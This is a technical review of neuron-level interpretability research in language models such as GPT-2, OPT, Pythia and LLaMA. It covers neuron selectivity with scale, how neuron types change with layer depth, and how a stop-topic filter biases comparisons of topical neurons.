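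The model's prediction about selectivity is easier to test. As networks grow, Rosetta neurons should on average respond more selectively to a single concept, while other neurons should remain as mixed as before or become more so. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

### Do Rosetta neurons become more selective?

The team tested the prediction by measuring the kurtosis of each neuron's vocabulary projection, which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. In Pythia, the average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. The pattern was the same in OPT and Qwen-2.5. The matching procedure uses only activations and kurtosis uses only output weights, so matching does not automatically favour neurons with high kurtosis.

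A few extreme neurons can raise an average, so not every Rosetta neuron necessarily becomes more selective. Low kurtosis is also weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence, making most capitalised tokens more likely and most lower-case tokens less likely. These neurons have a clear function, but their kurtosis is probably low because they affect so many tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues also split neurons in Llama and Gemma into separate channels and found concepts that the ordinary projection had hidden.

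Dravid and colleagues also ran a second test to see which kinds of text activate Rosetta neurons most. For each neuron in Pythia, they took the 20 strongest activations and sorted the source documents into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. They then divided each category's share of these activations by its share of all tokens. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so if it supplied 24% of the strongest activations, its value would be 2.

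The values for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for prose and conversation fell. All Pythia models had the same training data, so the rise was not due to larger models being trained on more code. Random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no comparable shift. The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5. These results fit the idea that larger models have clean neurons for features further down the ranking, if specialised features tend to matter less for predicting text overall.

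### A neuron for JavaScript

As a case study, the researchers used one Rosetta neuron in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. For comparison, they did the same with a neuron from the same layer that also activates most strongly on JavaScript but has no match in OPT. They then continued training GPT-2 XL on each selection and measured its perplexity on other JavaScript code, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

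| Selection | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Other JavaScript neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |
| No further training | | 6.73 |

The Rosetta neuron identified almost all the JavaScript, and its selection was nearly as useful for training as the real JavaScript subset. The other neuron was barely better than chance at identifying JavaScript, although a language model had labelled it a JavaScript neuron based on its strongest activations. This neuron mostly picked out code in languages common on the web, such as PHP. The result supports Gurnee and colleagues' warning that the strongest activations can suggest a much narrower concept than the one a neuron represents.

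The researchers chose the Rosetta neuron before testing it on the new collection, because it had the highest activations in the original matching data among neurons with a JavaScript label. The 0.98 therefore did not come from trying many neurons on the test. But it describes only one carefully chosen neuron, and the collection contains only six programming languages, so a neuron that also responded to other text, such as cooking recipes, would have scored just as well.

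### Why a random sample can show the opposite trend

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 random neurons from models of each size and concluded that larger models are less monosemantic. The researchers calculated a monosemanticity score for each neuron on different inputs, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the scores for the concept that stood out most with the scores for inputs in general. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, ranging from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The statistic fell with model size for natural languages, programming languages and sources of text, all taken from the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues.

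This does not necessarily conflict with a growing number of selective neurons. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons has 1,000 Rosetta neurons. If the number of Rosetta neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 10,500. A random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about 25 Rosetta neurons in the small model but about 5 in the large one. The average neuron in the sample could therefore become less selective even if every Rosetta neuron became more selective.

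The number of Rosetta neurons also differs from the number of monosemantic neurons. A neuron can represent a single concept that the other model doesn't have, and two neurons can match because both respond to the same pair of concepts. This difference may grow with model size as neurons split concepts into narrower ones. If one model divides words in capitals into abbreviations and shouting, and another divides them by language, these neurons may each represent one concept without having a close match in the other model. The answer also depends on how broad a concept may be. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs represents one concept if "mammals" counts as one, and two if each species counts separately.

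### Would the same pattern hold in LLaMA?

Qwen-2.5 is the closest of the four families to LLaMA because its neurons are also gated. However, matching may undercount gated neurons. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so a neuron in Qwen-2.5 may have strongly negative activations on the same texts where its counterpart in OPT has positive ones. Matching by highest correlation would miss this pair because their correlation would be negative. If training produces both signs equally often, this could affect up to half of the possible matches. The growth with model size could stay the same, but directly comparing counts between gated and ungated families would be unfair. Kurtosis does not have this problem because reversing all the signs leaves it unchanged.

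How a model family is trained can also matter. Dravid and colleagues found similar power laws in several families of image models, but not in DINOv3, whose developers constrained the model's internal representations during training. The results for four language families make a similar trend in LLaMA plausible, but it still needs to be tested.

Even if LLaMA follows the power law, the law does little to explain why LLaMA's neurons gave a weak topical signal in Lim and Lauw's test. With an exponent of 0.6, the share of Rosetta neurons should fall by 57% from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, whose topics are still clearly above chance, but by only about 5% from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA-7B.

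## What changes from the first layers to the last?

Neurons near the input mostly respond to particular tokens and positions, while neurons near the output mostly raise or lower the probabilities of particular next tokens. In between, neurons that respond to the subject or type of a text become more common. Researchers have documented this sequence best in GPT-2 and other models with ungated neurons, and only parts of it in LLaMA. The sequence matters for comparing the two families because Lim and Lauw report averages over all layers, which can hide a strong signal in a few layers.

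### From surface patterns to meaning

An early and influential version of this claim comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The model in that study has 247 million parameters and 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, and was trained only on Wikipedia articles. Its neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The researchers picked ten random neurons in each layer, 160 in all. They ran the model on every sentence of its training data, recorded each neuron's activation after every token, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. A graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated final word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

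The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns were more prominent from layer 10 (a relative depth of about 0.63) onward. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

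In a second experiment, which did not depend on human labels, the researchers took 100 neurons per layer and removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each neuron's 50 top texts. Removing the last token had less effect on the activation in upper layers than in lower ones, as we would expect if upper neurons depend less on the final word.

The annotation has no random baseline, and only one student judged each neuron. This weakens the claim that every neuron has a pattern, but it affects the difference between layers less, because the procedure was the same for every layer. The model also processed only one sentence at a time, which is a bigger problem for comparing layers. The annotation probably missed neurons' responses to things that only a longer passage reveals, such as whether the writer is British or American.

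To study the neurons' outputs, the researchers compared the highest-ranked token in each neuron's vocabulary projection with the token that followed its top text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% from layer 11 on. The rate expected by chance is about 0.0004%, since the vocabulary has around 270,000 tokens. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part" most, and that word came next in 92% of the neuron's 50 top texts.

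The lack of agreement in early layers can mean that early neurons don't predict the next token. It can also mean that later layers must transform these neurons' output before the unembedding matrix can use it, which the researchers consider possible. Even in late layers, single neurons rarely determine the outcome. In every layer, for at least 68% of examples, the token that the whole MLP block promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

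### Dead neurons and token detectors

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined early layers in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so a neuron is either active or outputs zero. They called a neuron dead if it was never active in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, program code, mathematics and online discussions.

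Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and they made up over 70% of neurons in some layers of the largest model. The live neurons in these layers also activated less often than those elsewhere.

A dead neuron may still be useful if it responds to a rare pattern. A pattern that occurs once in 100 million tokens has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20 million, but it would appear about 1,800 times in OPT's 180 billion training tokens. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of surface patterns, so many of these can have their own neuron in a large model, whereas later layers deal with far more concepts than they have neurons.

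Some live neurons in the first half do respond to just one word. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to meet three conditions:

1. At most five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. The neuron activates at least 95% of the time that such a token occurs, whatever the preceding text.
3. The tokens that meet the second condition together account for at least 95% of its activations.

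The second condition excludes, for example, a neuron that activates on "bank" only in texts about money. Each detector usually responded to variants of the same word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors, more than any smaller model in the family, but these are only 0.2% of the about 2.36 million neurons that its published dimensions imply.

Token detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. In the largest model, no single layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover over 10,000. Models with at least 13 billion parameters have many detectors in the first layer. In smaller models, the number rises over the first few layers and then falls. Voita and colleagues found similar trends for neurons that respond to sequences of two or three tokens.

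These results are hard to reconcile with the superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in the early layers of Pythia, where many unrelated phrases share a neuron. There are far more phrases than tokens, so a model could dedicate neurons to common tokens and still need to combine neurons to represent phrases. But if early layers have so many unused neurons, it is unclear why phrases would need to share neurons. The neurons that seem dead may respond to rare phrases, or OPT and Pythia may differ because Pythia uses GELU.

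In over 80% of token detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate the neuron, and the tokens they promote most are plausible continuations. The residual stream starts with a representation of the current token and has to end with a prediction of the next one, so these neurons seem to remove information that the model no longer needs.

Factors other than size also matter, even within this family. OPT-350M has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to a wider range of tokens than those of the other models. It also normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others do so before each block. Voita and colleagues suspect that this difference is the cause. The Wikipedia model from the earlier study used ReLU, but its share of active neurons fell towards layer 10 of 16, so its activity was not sparsest near the input either.

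### Can a neuron in GPT-2 or LLaMA be dead?

The definition of a dead neuron relies on ReLU's exact zeros, which the functions in GPT-2 and LLaMA do not produce for negative inputs:

| Input | ReLU (OPT) | GELU (GPT-2) | Swish (LLaMA's gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |

GPT-2 could also have neurons that are effectively dead. If a neuron's input stayed below −3 on all text, its activation would always be close to zero. The number of neurons counted as dead would depend on the cut-off a researcher chose.

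In LLaMA, a neuron with a negative gate input can still be active. If the gate input is −3 and the linear value is 4, the activation is −0.57, which is far from zero. A neuron is close to dead only if its activation stays small on all text. The negative gate inputs that Oh and colleagues found in the early layers of OLMo-1B therefore do not show that those neurons are dead. Voita and colleagues' figure of 70% dead neurons cannot be carried over to LLaMA, and a fair comparison would need to measure the size of each neuron's contribution in both model families.

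### Neurons that track position

Some neurons in OPT respond to where a token is in the text instead of what it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) × Σₚ [ fₚ × log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) × log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions (2,048), fₚ is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is its average frequency over all positions. If position makes no difference, fₚ always equals f and the result is zero. With natural logarithms, a neuron always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69, while one active 50% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second scores 0.005. The threshold for a positional neuron was 0.05.

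In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer switch on and off at regular intervals, shifted relative to one another so that together they cover every position. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models had none, and their positional neurons had less precise patterns.

Like OPT, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector at the input. LLaMA instead uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention blocks by an angle that depends on position. LLaMA may still have positional neurons, but their form could be different. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without any position vectors, and it still developed positional neurons, although none that oscillated.

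Voita and colleagues report that the output of strongly positional neurons does not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens, so projecting that output onto the vocabulary would not reveal what these neurons do.

### First-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text

First-layer neurons can respond to more than single tokens and positions. In GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP block in each layer, so even these neurons receive information from earlier tokens. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used this to find hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to general properties of the surrounding text.

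Attention consists of several heads, each of which computes a weighted average over the text so far. Gibson used six heads in the first layer that spread their weights over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. To make the weights add up to one, each head divides them by their sum. This sum varies little between typical texts, so Gibson measured it once on a single "calibration text" and then treated it as a constant. With the current token fixed, the six heads' combined contribution to the input of neuron j becomes approximately

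Σᵢ pᵢ × c(j, tᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight of position i, tᵢ is the token there, and c(j, tᵢ) is a fixed number for each neuron and token. The heads thus provide a weighted count of the words in the text. Ranking the whole vocabulary by c shows which surrounding words raise or lower a neuron's input, without the need to collect activations from a large body of text.

The words that most raise neuron 704's input include "favour", "centre", "Labour", "London" and "NHS", while those that most lower it include "favor", "center", "mom", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson describes the neuron as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. The lists contain places and institutions as well as spellings, so the neuron may respond more broadly to a text's regional origin. Other first-layer neurons respond to texts about astronomy or religion, or to program code.

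The approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' actual contribution on 1,000 web texts. It was less accurate for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of function words. Gibson replaced the current token with "the" in these measurements, so they show how context shifts a neuron's input. They don't show how often the neuron activates in ordinary text, because that also depends on the current token.

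These neurons are a limited exception to the rule that early layers detect only surface patterns. A weighted word count is enough to identify a text's subject or regional origin, as the results of *Deep de Finetti* also suggest, but it can't represent how words combine. A neuron may therefore respond to a high-level property before the model has done much processing, so a topical neuron in the first layer is not surprising in itself.

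A model's architecture determines whether its first-layer neurons can respond to context. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, point out that Pythia computes attention and the MLP block in parallel, so its first-layer neurons depend only on the current token. GPT-2 and LLaMA compute attention before the MLP block, so their first-layer neurons can also respond to earlier tokens. But Gibson left out models with rotary position embeddings, which include LLaMA, because in those models an attention head's preference for one token over another can change with position.

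### Neurons that recur across five training runs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives the most detailed account of where different kinds of neurons occur in GPT-2. The researchers ran five versions each of GPT-2 small and medium on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in every version. The versions of each size differed only in their random starting weights.

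For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. To test whether individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer, they repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons. A neuron counted as universal if its highest correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the four models.

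In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, fewer than the roughly 1,530 (4.2%) in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small may be an outlier. It has unusually many neurons with similar weights, and only 1.3% of neurons were universal in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of neurons. The higher count in GPT-2 small therefore may not contradict the growth in matching neurons that Dravid and colleagues found.

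Many universal neurons had a clear interpretation, and the researchers grouped them into families. Layers in the table are numbered from 0, so the last of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers is layer 23.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Typical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | A particular word or part of a word | 0 and 1 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | 4 to 6 |
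| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the model |

The single-token family includes neurons for individual letters, which respond most strongly to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Another large family responds to topics and contexts, such as medical texts or places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. The researchers found these neurons hard to identify automatically and believe they missed many. This family is the closest to what Lim and Lauw call topical neurons.

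A universal neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other model, which supports the idea that neurons specialise by depth. But all five models have the same number of layers, so this result can't show whether relative depth is the right way to match layers in GPT-2 with layers in LLaMA.

The output of neurons in earlier layers is harder to describe, because it may affect later parts of the model rather than the prediction directly. For example, when one neuron in layer 4 is active, it causes an attention head in layer 5 to direct more of its attention to a marker at the start of the text. The marker carries no information about the content, so this effectively switches the head off, a function that a list of the tokens the neuron promotes would not reveal.

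### From promoting tokens to suppressing them

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) compares early neurons to sensory neurons and late ones to motor neurons. The analogy fits GPT-2's later layers well because many neurons there are easier to describe by their effect on the next token than by the texts that activate them.

The five-run study identified prediction and suppression neurons by the high kurtosis of their vocabulary projections. It separated the two types by skewness, which is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the halfway point, then gave way suddenly to suppression neurons close to the output. The pattern was almost identical in all five runs.

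GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output, which could have distorted the result. The researchers repeated the analysis in five Pythia models, which use separate matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found largely the same pattern. The pattern therefore holds across a 17-fold range of sizes, at least in models with GELU neurons.

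Some suppression neurons lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. These neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set. The researchers suggest that the neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain, and reduce the model's confidence in it. A neuron that suppresses years can therefore still be about years, and a test that looked only at promoted tokens would miss it.

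Even in the last layer, a neuron can have an important function without favouring any tokens. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium has exceptionally large weights, but its direct effect on the token scores varies less between tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. It acts through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. The neuron's large contribution to the residual stream has little direct effect through the unembedding matrix, but it increases this divisor and so shrinks all the scores. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second, but halving both scores makes it only 2.7 times as likely. In an experiment, forcing the neuron's activation up made the model's predictions less certain but hardly changed the rank of the correct token.

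Lad and colleagues combine such findings into four stages. The model first merges neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into predictions, and finally removes what would distort the result. In their own experiments on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer to get an intermediate prediction. Over roughly the first half of the model, this prediction barely moved closer to the final one.

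They also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Changing the first layer ruined the models' predictions, but changes away from the ends of the network left most predictions intact. Since swapping neighbouring layers in the middle did little harm, the order of processing there can't be very strict. The researchers also describe the boundaries between the stages as fuzzy. We should therefore not expect a layer in one model to have an exact counterpart at the same relative depth in another.

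### GPT-2 and LLaMA at the same relative depth

The clearest parallel in LLaMA is in the later layers. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, these layers contain most of the neurons whose output weights align most strongly with particular tokens. Alignment here is the largest absolute dot product between a neuron's output weights and any token's unembedding vector. The sign is ignored because it is arbitrary for gated neurons.

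In layer 13 (counting from 0) of this 16-layer model, five of the first 20 neurons score between 0.16 and 0.31, and the other 15 score at most 0.11. One of the five aligns with "coming", "Coming" and "Up", and another with "det", "Det" and "DET". The weaker ones align with unrelated fragments. This evidence is informal and has no random baseline. Dot products also increase with the length of the output weight vectors, so part of the rise across layers could come from longer vectors instead of better alignment.

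A late LLaMA neuron could be strongly aligned, with a very clear effect on one word, and still fail Lim and Lauw's test for a topic. A topic needs ten words, and their procedure for LLaMA ignores capitalisation, so "coming" and "Coming" would count as one.

The table compares the two families at similar relative depths. The LLaMA entries for the middle and last layers come from the weight comparison by Gerstner and Schütze.

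| Part of the network | GPT-2 | LLaMA | Is the match shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eighth | Neurons for single tokens and positions, some for surrounding text | No comparable count | No, assumed |
| About 0.2 to 0.4 | Neurons for the previous token | Many neurons write to a direction they also read | No, different measurements |
| Second half | Prediction neurons become more common | Alignment with single tokens becomes stronger | In outline, for one small model |
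| Last layers | Suppression neurons become more common than prediction neurons | Linear and output weights tend to oppose each other | No, assumed |

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons may correspond to the feature-building stage and depletion neurons to the final stage. If correct, this hypothesis would extend the four stages to LLaMA, but weights alone don't reliably predict a gated neuron's effect.

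Findings about the first layers of GPT-2 may not hold for Llama. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same method to both models for six kinds of knowledge, including languages and capitals. It identified the 200 most important attention neurons (units inside the attention blocks), then ranked each model's attention and MLP blocks by how strongly their output matched these neurons. In GPT-2, the first MLP block ranked first for all six kinds of knowledge, and the second was always in the top ten. In Llama, neither block appeared in any top ten, and only one of the 60 entries came from before layer 12.

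This suggests that the earliest MLP blocks contribute more directly to recalling facts in GPT-2 than in Llama. The ranking uses dot products, so a block with a large output can rank highly even if its direction matches only moderately well. It also scores whole blocks, so single neurons in the two families could still be more alike than it suggests.

Lim and Lauw's averages are not enough to determine how topics vary with depth, but they limit the possibilities. On the direct path, the best topics in LLaMA-7B score only 0.004 above random pools on average. If this excess came entirely from the last quarter of the layers, with the rest exactly at chance, the average excess in that quarter would be only 0.016. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding excess over all layers is at least 0.054. A strong topical signal confined to LLaMA's last layers is therefore unlikely unless earlier layers score below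 chance, which is possible because LLaMA's pools on this path contain fewer words than random ones.

The complete path gives LLaMA-7B a larger excess of 0.029. The two paths are identical in the last layer and differ by only a few layers just before it, so most of the additional signal probably comes from neurons further from the output, whose contribution passes through many later layers. This strengthens the suspicion that those later layers create some of the topics attributed to single neurons on the complete path. Scores for each layer on both paths, with a random vector as a control at each starting point, would show how large this effect is.

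## How much of the signal in larger models comes from very common words?

Very common words account for at most about a tenth of the topics that Lim and Lauw extracted from GPT-2, and a smaller share in LLaMA. However, their method of filtering out these topics affects the comparison between GPT-2 models of different sizes. Two other effects are easy to confuse with this one. Some neurons promote frequent tokens such as "and" and "the", and some residual dimensions take on huge values at tokens that carry almost no information, such as the first token of a text. The evidence does not show that any of the three effects grows steadily with model size.

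### Topics that recur in many neurons

Lim and Lauw leave function words out of their word list, but other words can still recur in the topics of many neurons. They count a word as frequent if it occurs in more than 2.5% of extracted topics. They remove any topic in which more than five of the ten words are frequent, which they call a stop topic.

Stop topics can be the most coherent topics in their pools, as two examples from GPT-2 XL show. The first comes from neuron 5201 in layer 26, on the complete path. It contains the seven days of the week with "morning", "night" and "day", and has an NPMI of 0.331. The neuron's next best topic, a set of conversational words, scores only 0.179. The second comes from a residual dimension in layer 2. It contains abbreviated months and parts of web addresses ("jan", "apr", "www", "https"), and scores 0.317.

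The filter therefore removes some very coherent topics. This is deliberate, because a topic found in a large share of pools is weak evidence of what any one neuron does. But the filter is based only on words, so it would also remove the topic of a neuron that really did specialise in days of the week.

Weekdays probably recur because their unembedding vectors are similar, so anything that promotes "Monday" tends to promote "Thursday" too. For neuron 5201, the weekdays seem to come from the later layers. None of the neuron's eight topics on the direct path, which skips those layers, is about weekdays.

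"Frequent" here means frequent among topics, not in ordinary text. The filter kept the conversational topic of neuron 5201, which includes "like", "know", "going" and "feel", all far more common in everyday writing than "Wednesday". The filtered results therefore still contain topics made of common words, and Lim and Lauw do not report how many.

### How many topics does the filter remove?

Each word set yields one topic, so the table compares the number of word sets per pool before filtering with the number of topics left afterwards. It covers the positive pools of MLP neurons. The fourth column gives the percentage of pools in which a word must appear in a topic to count as frequent, and the last column repeats the best-topic scores for comparison.

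| Model and path | Word sets before | Topics after | Pools needed | Removed | Best topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, complete | 6.90 | 6.76 | 17% | 2% | 0.202 |
| GPT-2 medium, complete | 5.45 | 4.89 | 14% | 10% | 0.192 |
| GPT-2 large, complete | 8.42 | 8.26 | 21% | 2% | 0.221 |
| GPT-2 XL, complete | 11.34 | 10.88 | 28% | 4% | 0.232 |
| GPT-2 small, direct | 9.86 | 9.76 | 25% | 1% | 0.218 |
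| GPT-2 medium, direct | 11.03 | 10.84 | 28% | 2% | 0.232 |
| GPT-2 large, direct | 9.27 | 8.37 | 23% | 10% | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 XL, direct | 10.02 | 9.12 | 25% | 9% | 0.199 |
| LLaMA-7B, complete | 7.22 | 6.98 | 18% | 3% | 0.128 |
| LLaMA-13B, complete | 7.35 | 7.35 | 18% | 0% | 0.122 |

This arithmetic is rough because the averages seem to cover only pools with at least one topic, so a pool that the filter empties drops out of the average. In GPT-2 small's negative pools, the average rises slightly after filtering, from 2.07 to 2.08. For LLaMA-7B on the complete path, counting the empty pools raises the loss from 3% to about 4%. Lim and Lauw also say that LLaMA's figures before filtering come from randomly selected layers, while those after filtering cover all layers.

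On the complete path, the loss shows no trend with model size. On the direct path, it rises from 1% or 2% in the two smaller GPT-2 models to 9% or 10% in the two larger ones, but it is zero in both sizes of LLaMA.

### Why the same filter is not equally strict

The 2.5% cut-off is stricter when pools have fewer topics, because a word can appear in only one topic per pool. If "Monday" appears in a topic in 20% of pools and each pool has 6.9 topics, it is in 2.9% of all topics and counts as frequent. With 11.34 topics per pool, it is in only 1.8% and does not count. On the complete path, the filter is therefore strictest for GPT-2 medium, which also loses the most topics, and most lenient for XL. The jump on the direct path needs another explanation, because there the number of pools a word must appear in to count as frequent is similar for all four sizes.

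The number of available words matters too. Topics always have ten words, so the average word appears in a smaller share of topics when the vocabulary is larger. That share is about 0.05% in GPT-2, with about 19,000 words available, and 0.03% in LLaMA, with 36,000. A word must therefore be about 48 times as frequent as average to reach the cut-off in GPT-2, and 90 times in LLaMA.

So a loss of zero does not prove that LLaMA-13B has no recurring topics. Lim and Lauw print full examples for two of its MLP neurons, both from layer 3. Each has a topic that includes "www", "http", "https" and "upload", much like the web addresses in GPT-2 XL's stop topic. Two examples are too few to tell how common such topics are, but they show that the filter can miss them. A fairer filter would set its cut-off as a share of pools instead of topics, or remove the same list of words from every model.

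### How the filter affects the comparison by size

On the direct path, GPT-2 XL has slightly more word sets per pool than GPT-2 small before filtering, but fewer topics after filtering. The finding that XL has fewer topics on this path therefore depends entirely on the filter.

The filter may also have lowered the scores of the best topics. In the three GPT-2 cases where it removed 9% or 10% of topics, the best remaining topic averages between 0.188 and 0.199. In the other five, where it removed 4% or less, the average is between 0.202 and 0.232. We would expect this pattern if stop topics tend to be the best in their pools, as in the two examples above. On the direct path, the filter removed nearly one topic per pool in XL, compared with one for every ten pools in small. The decline in the best topic's score from small to XL on this path may therefore be due more to the filter than to the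 neurons. Best-topic scores from before filtering would show whether it is.

On the complete path, the filter makes little difference to the main trend, as the count rises by just over 60% between small and XL both before and after filtering. The filter can't explain LLaMA's low scores either, because it removed few of LLaMA's topics. LLaMA-7B averaged 0.24 stop topics per pool, so at least three quarters of its pools kept their best topic.

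Lim and Lauw report two different random baselines for GPT-2, 0.145 and 0.097, and the stop-topic filter probably doesn't explain the difference. The lower baseline is based on about 9% fewer topics, which would fit if they had removed stop topics from only that one. But the average topic score also falls, from 0.064 to 0.029. Removing so few topics would lower the average that much only if they had an average NPMI of about 0.41, well above even the weekday topic.

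This guess has another problem. A random pool of 900 tokens has a 1.8% chance of containing any given token. With 5.77 topics per pool, a word that corresponds to one token can be in at most 0.3% of random topics. A word would need to correspond to about nine tokens to reach 2.5%, so the filter would remove almost nothing if it used the random pools' own word counts. The difference between the baselines remains unexplained.

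### Neurons that promote common tokens

A neuron can also specialise in common tokens, which is a property of the model, not the method. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, found such neurons in the chat version of Llama-2-7B while looking for neurons that help the model answer particular questions. Some neurons kept turning up whatever the question was about.

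The team used 552 exam questions from six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. They gave the model several possible answers to each question and asked it to reply only with the letter of the correct one. To score a neuron, they varied its linear value in steps from zero to its actual value. At each step, they measured how sensitive the probability of the correct letter was to a small change in this value. They then multiplied the average sensitivity by the actual value to get the neuron's attribution, an estimate of how much it contributed to the answer.

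Each question thus has a list of neurons with a high attribution. To favour neurons that are specific to a question, Chen and colleagues calculate

score = attribution × log(number of lists / (number of lists that include the neuron + 1))

With 500 lists, a neuron on 4 of them has its attribution multiplied by log 100, or 4.6, while a neuron on 249 has it multiplied by only log 2, or 0.69. The team then removes neurons that appear on more than a set percentage of lists, which it calls common neurons. According to the team's case studies, these neurons express option letters such as "A" and "B", punctuation, and words such as "and" and "the". They are concentrated in the top layer, whereas neurons specific to a school subject cluster in the middle layers.

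To check that the remaining neurons were specific, the researchers changed the neurons' values and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They divided the average change for related questions by the change for unrelated ones, so a higher ratio means a more specific effect.

| Questions | Change to neurons | Ratio with common neurons | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|---|
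| School subjects | Boosted | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| School subjects | Suppressed | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Languages | Boosted | 10.4 | 41.2 |
| Languages | Suppressed | 8.5 | 36.0 |

Leaving out the common neurons made the effect between 1.6 and 4.2 times as specific, so these neurons do influence answers on many subjects. But some of them are common because every answer in this task is a single letter, which makes a neuron that promotes "B" useful for questions about both chemistry and geography. With free-form answers, the set of common neurons would probably be different.

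Since Lim and Lauw's word list excludes "and" and "the", a top-layer neuron that responds mainly to these words could seem to have no topic, or a misleading one based on the other tokens in its pool. But these neurons can't explain much of LLaMA's weak topical signal, because the top layer is one of 32 equal layers in LLaMA-7B and holds only about 3% of its neurons. Even if every neuron there had a best-topic score of zero, the average for the whole model would be only about 3% lower.

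A neuron could also favour common tokens in general rather than particular ones. Such a token-frequency neuron would raise each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose one token is 100 times as frequent as another and the neuron adds 0.1 times the log frequency to each score. This multiplies the frequent token's probability relative to the rare one's by 100^0.1, or about 1.6. A negative activation would favour rare tokens instead. Favouring common tokens could be useful when the model is uncertain, because word frequency is a reasonable basis for a guess. The neuron would be hard to detect from a list of the tokens it promotes, which would be common words with no shared subject.

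Chen and colleagues also tested their method on Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-2-7B, so their results can't show whether larger models have more common neurons. Testing this would require counting common neurons in several sizes of one model family, with the same questions and cut-off.

### Huge values at uninformative tokens

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few residual dimensions at a few positions in the text. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that these values can be nearly the same whatever the input is, according to the summary by Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Attention heads direct much of their attention to the tokens with these values. Such a token is called an attention sink and is often the first one in the text.

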